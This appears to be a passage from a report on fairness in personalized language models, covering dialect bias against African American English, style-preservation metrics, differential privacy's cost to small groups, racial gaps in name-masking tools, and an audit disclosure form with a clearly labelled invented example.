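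There is strong evidence that language models treat speakers of African American English unequally. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), researchers asked models to make hypothetical decisions about people based on how they spoke. The models were more likely to assign speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Training on human feedback, which developers often use to reduce bias, didn't remove this prejudice. One cause may be a shortage of training examples. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites an estimate that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

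One way to limit unequal treatment is to translate a request into standard English before the model answers it. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (2025) did this for questions about companies' privacy policies. The translation, combined with a second model that had instructions about the dialect, reduced the largest performance gap between dialects by up to 82%. The argument for translating is that a person's phrasing doesn't change what a privacy policy means, so it shouldn't affect the answer.

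The case against turning everyone's writing into standard English is that people may want to sound like themselves, and the change treats one group's style as an error. Writing could also become more uniform over time. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which writers and a language model influence each other. In it, a shared language model can draw everyone toward a single norm, while personalized ones can let each author settle on a different style.

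A personalized model may also imitate a user's dialect badly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models used too few of the dialect's grammatical features and relied on stereotypes about its speakers. A system designed to respect a user's style could therefore produce a caricature of it.

Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different uses of the text. When the model judges or advises, dialect shouldn't change the result, and translating the request into the standard dialect first is reasonable if the translation keeps the meaning. When the model writes for the user, the user's own texts should set the style. An assistant can first work out the content from the translated request, then write it using the original texts as examples. This keeps the dialect out of the reasoning, but the provider still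 sees the user's dialect.

A job applicant may want a cover letter in standard English because employers discriminate, or may object if the assistant assumes that preference. The assistant should let the user choose a style and shouldn't guess it from the user's race. *Finding A Voice* (2025) cites an estimate that about 80% of African Americans speak African American English, and some speakers aren't African American.

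ROUGE is a poor test of whether a system preserves dialect. If a user would write "she running late again" and the system writes "she is running late again", ROUGE-1 is still 0.89 out of 1. An assessor could instead compare how often a feature appears in the generated texts and in the user's own:

$$\text{style ratio} = \frac{\text{uses per 1,000 words in generated texts}}{\text{uses per 1,000 words in the user's texts}}$$

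If a user leaves out "is" or "are" 12 times per 1,000 words, a rate of 2 per 1,000 in the generated text gives a ratio of 0.17, which suggests that the system is erasing the dialect. A rate of 30 per 1,000 gives a ratio of 2.5, which suggests caricature.

### Whether privacy remedies cost small groups more

Differential privacy, which limits each record's effect on a model and adds noise, can reduce accuracy more for small groups. Suppose the noise in one training step is as large as the greatest possible effect of ten records. If 900 records all push the model in the same direction, their combined effect can be 90 times as large as the noise. The combined effect of a group with only ten records in that step can at most equal the noise, so the model learns little about that group.

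Experiments have shown this pattern. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) describes a 2019 study in which Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov found larger accuracy losses for underrepresented groups. The paper's own experiments showed that private fine-tuning increased gender bias in language models. In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024), Islam, Wang and colleagues found that differential privacy can make a model worse at distinguishing between positive and negative examples from protected groups. The size of the effect depended on both the dataset and the level of privacy.

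None of these experiments tested a personalized language model, and how far their results apply to one depends on where the developer adds the noise. They are most relevant to parts that many users share, such as a base model or a pool of adapters, where a small group's records and everyone else's affect the same parameters. A per-user adapter learns from one person's records, so the noise should do the most harm to people with short histories, whatever their group. The results don't cover systems that only retrieve old texts, which may involve no private training.

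Privacy protection may degrade writing more than classification. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, trained five language models at four levels of privacy. Under stronger privacy, the models' texts were at least 77% shorter and at least 9% less grammatically correct, and their word pairs were at least 10% less varied. These are overall results, but a loss of variety would presumably matter most to people whose style is far from average.

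Small groups may also need more privacy protection, so weakening it isn't an obvious solution. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) suggests that speakers of minority languages may be easier to identify in specialized training data, though it doesn't measure this.

Tools that mask names have a clearer problem, which applies directly to any service that uses them on prompts. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested three such tools on customer-service messages. All three had significantly different error rates for different groups, with the most errors on names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) similarly found that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's tools for medical records recognized white and Hispanic names better than Black and Asian ones. Some free tools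 had smaller differences.

These tools have probably changed since then, but an assessor can easily repeat the test without knowing any user's background. The assessor puts names associated with different groups into the same set of emails and counts how many names the tool misses.

### A form for reporting what is missing

Tomar proposes nine items that every fairness audit should disclose. Three describe what the audit compared: the candidate methods, the rule for choosing between them, and any candidates that give identical predictions. Three help readers interpret the results: how much the results change in an ordinary rerun, how many group labels are available, and whether some groups' labels are missing more often. The last three describe who is worse off: gaps for combinations of attributes such as race and sex, the worst-off group's accuracy, and how often a different group becomes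 the worst off.

Rerunning Tomar's audit with every demographic label present changed the recommended method in 53.8% of comparisons. Hiding labels changed it in 37.3%, so the 37.3% figure alone is not evidence that hiding labels has a serious effect.

Tomar hid labels from the methods but kept them for the evaluation. LaMP lacks these labels, so an assessor using it can't fill in the last three items. The form below adds entries for what the data can't show. The example uses an invented study of a writing assistant, with invented results, on the version of LaMP's scholarly-title task that tests on new people. The detectable gaps assume the same variation in gain as before.

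| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | An open model on the company's own servers, with four of the author's past papers in each prompt |
| Comparisons | No profile, and four matched papers by other authors |
| People in the data | 2,500 authors with at least 50 papers in English, and one test paper each. Some "authors" may be several people with the same name. |
| People left out | Most doctoral students, people who publish less, and people who write mainly in other languages |
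| Missing fields | Age, gender, race and first language. The source never recorded them. It had authors' names, which LaMP leaves out. |
| Average result | A gain of 0.032, plus or minus 0.005. Matched papers by other authors gave 0.018. |
| Result of a rerun | A gain of 0.030 with a different random seed |
| What was estimated, and how | The change in gain when a history doubles in length, from a fitted line: 0.004, plus or minus 0.006. No proxy labels, because there was no labeled sample to check them against. |
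| Smallest detectable gap, if groups were known | 0.031 for a group with 5% of the authors, 0.022 for one with 10%, and 0.013 for two equal halves |
| Worst-served users | Not measured, because one paper per author is too few |
| Privacy | No outside provider received the texts. The profiles are not anonymous, since a web search for the titles can identify the authors. No attacks were tested. |
| Claims this study can't support | That the system treats demographic groups equally, that no group is worse off than without a profile, or that the results apply to emails or occasional writers |

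The company shouldn't replace "not measured" with "no difference found", because an average gain can hide a group that loses.

Testing more papers per author would let the company fill in the entry for the worst-served users and detect smaller gaps. The company would still need group labels, from a panel or another source, to report whether any demographic group is worse off.
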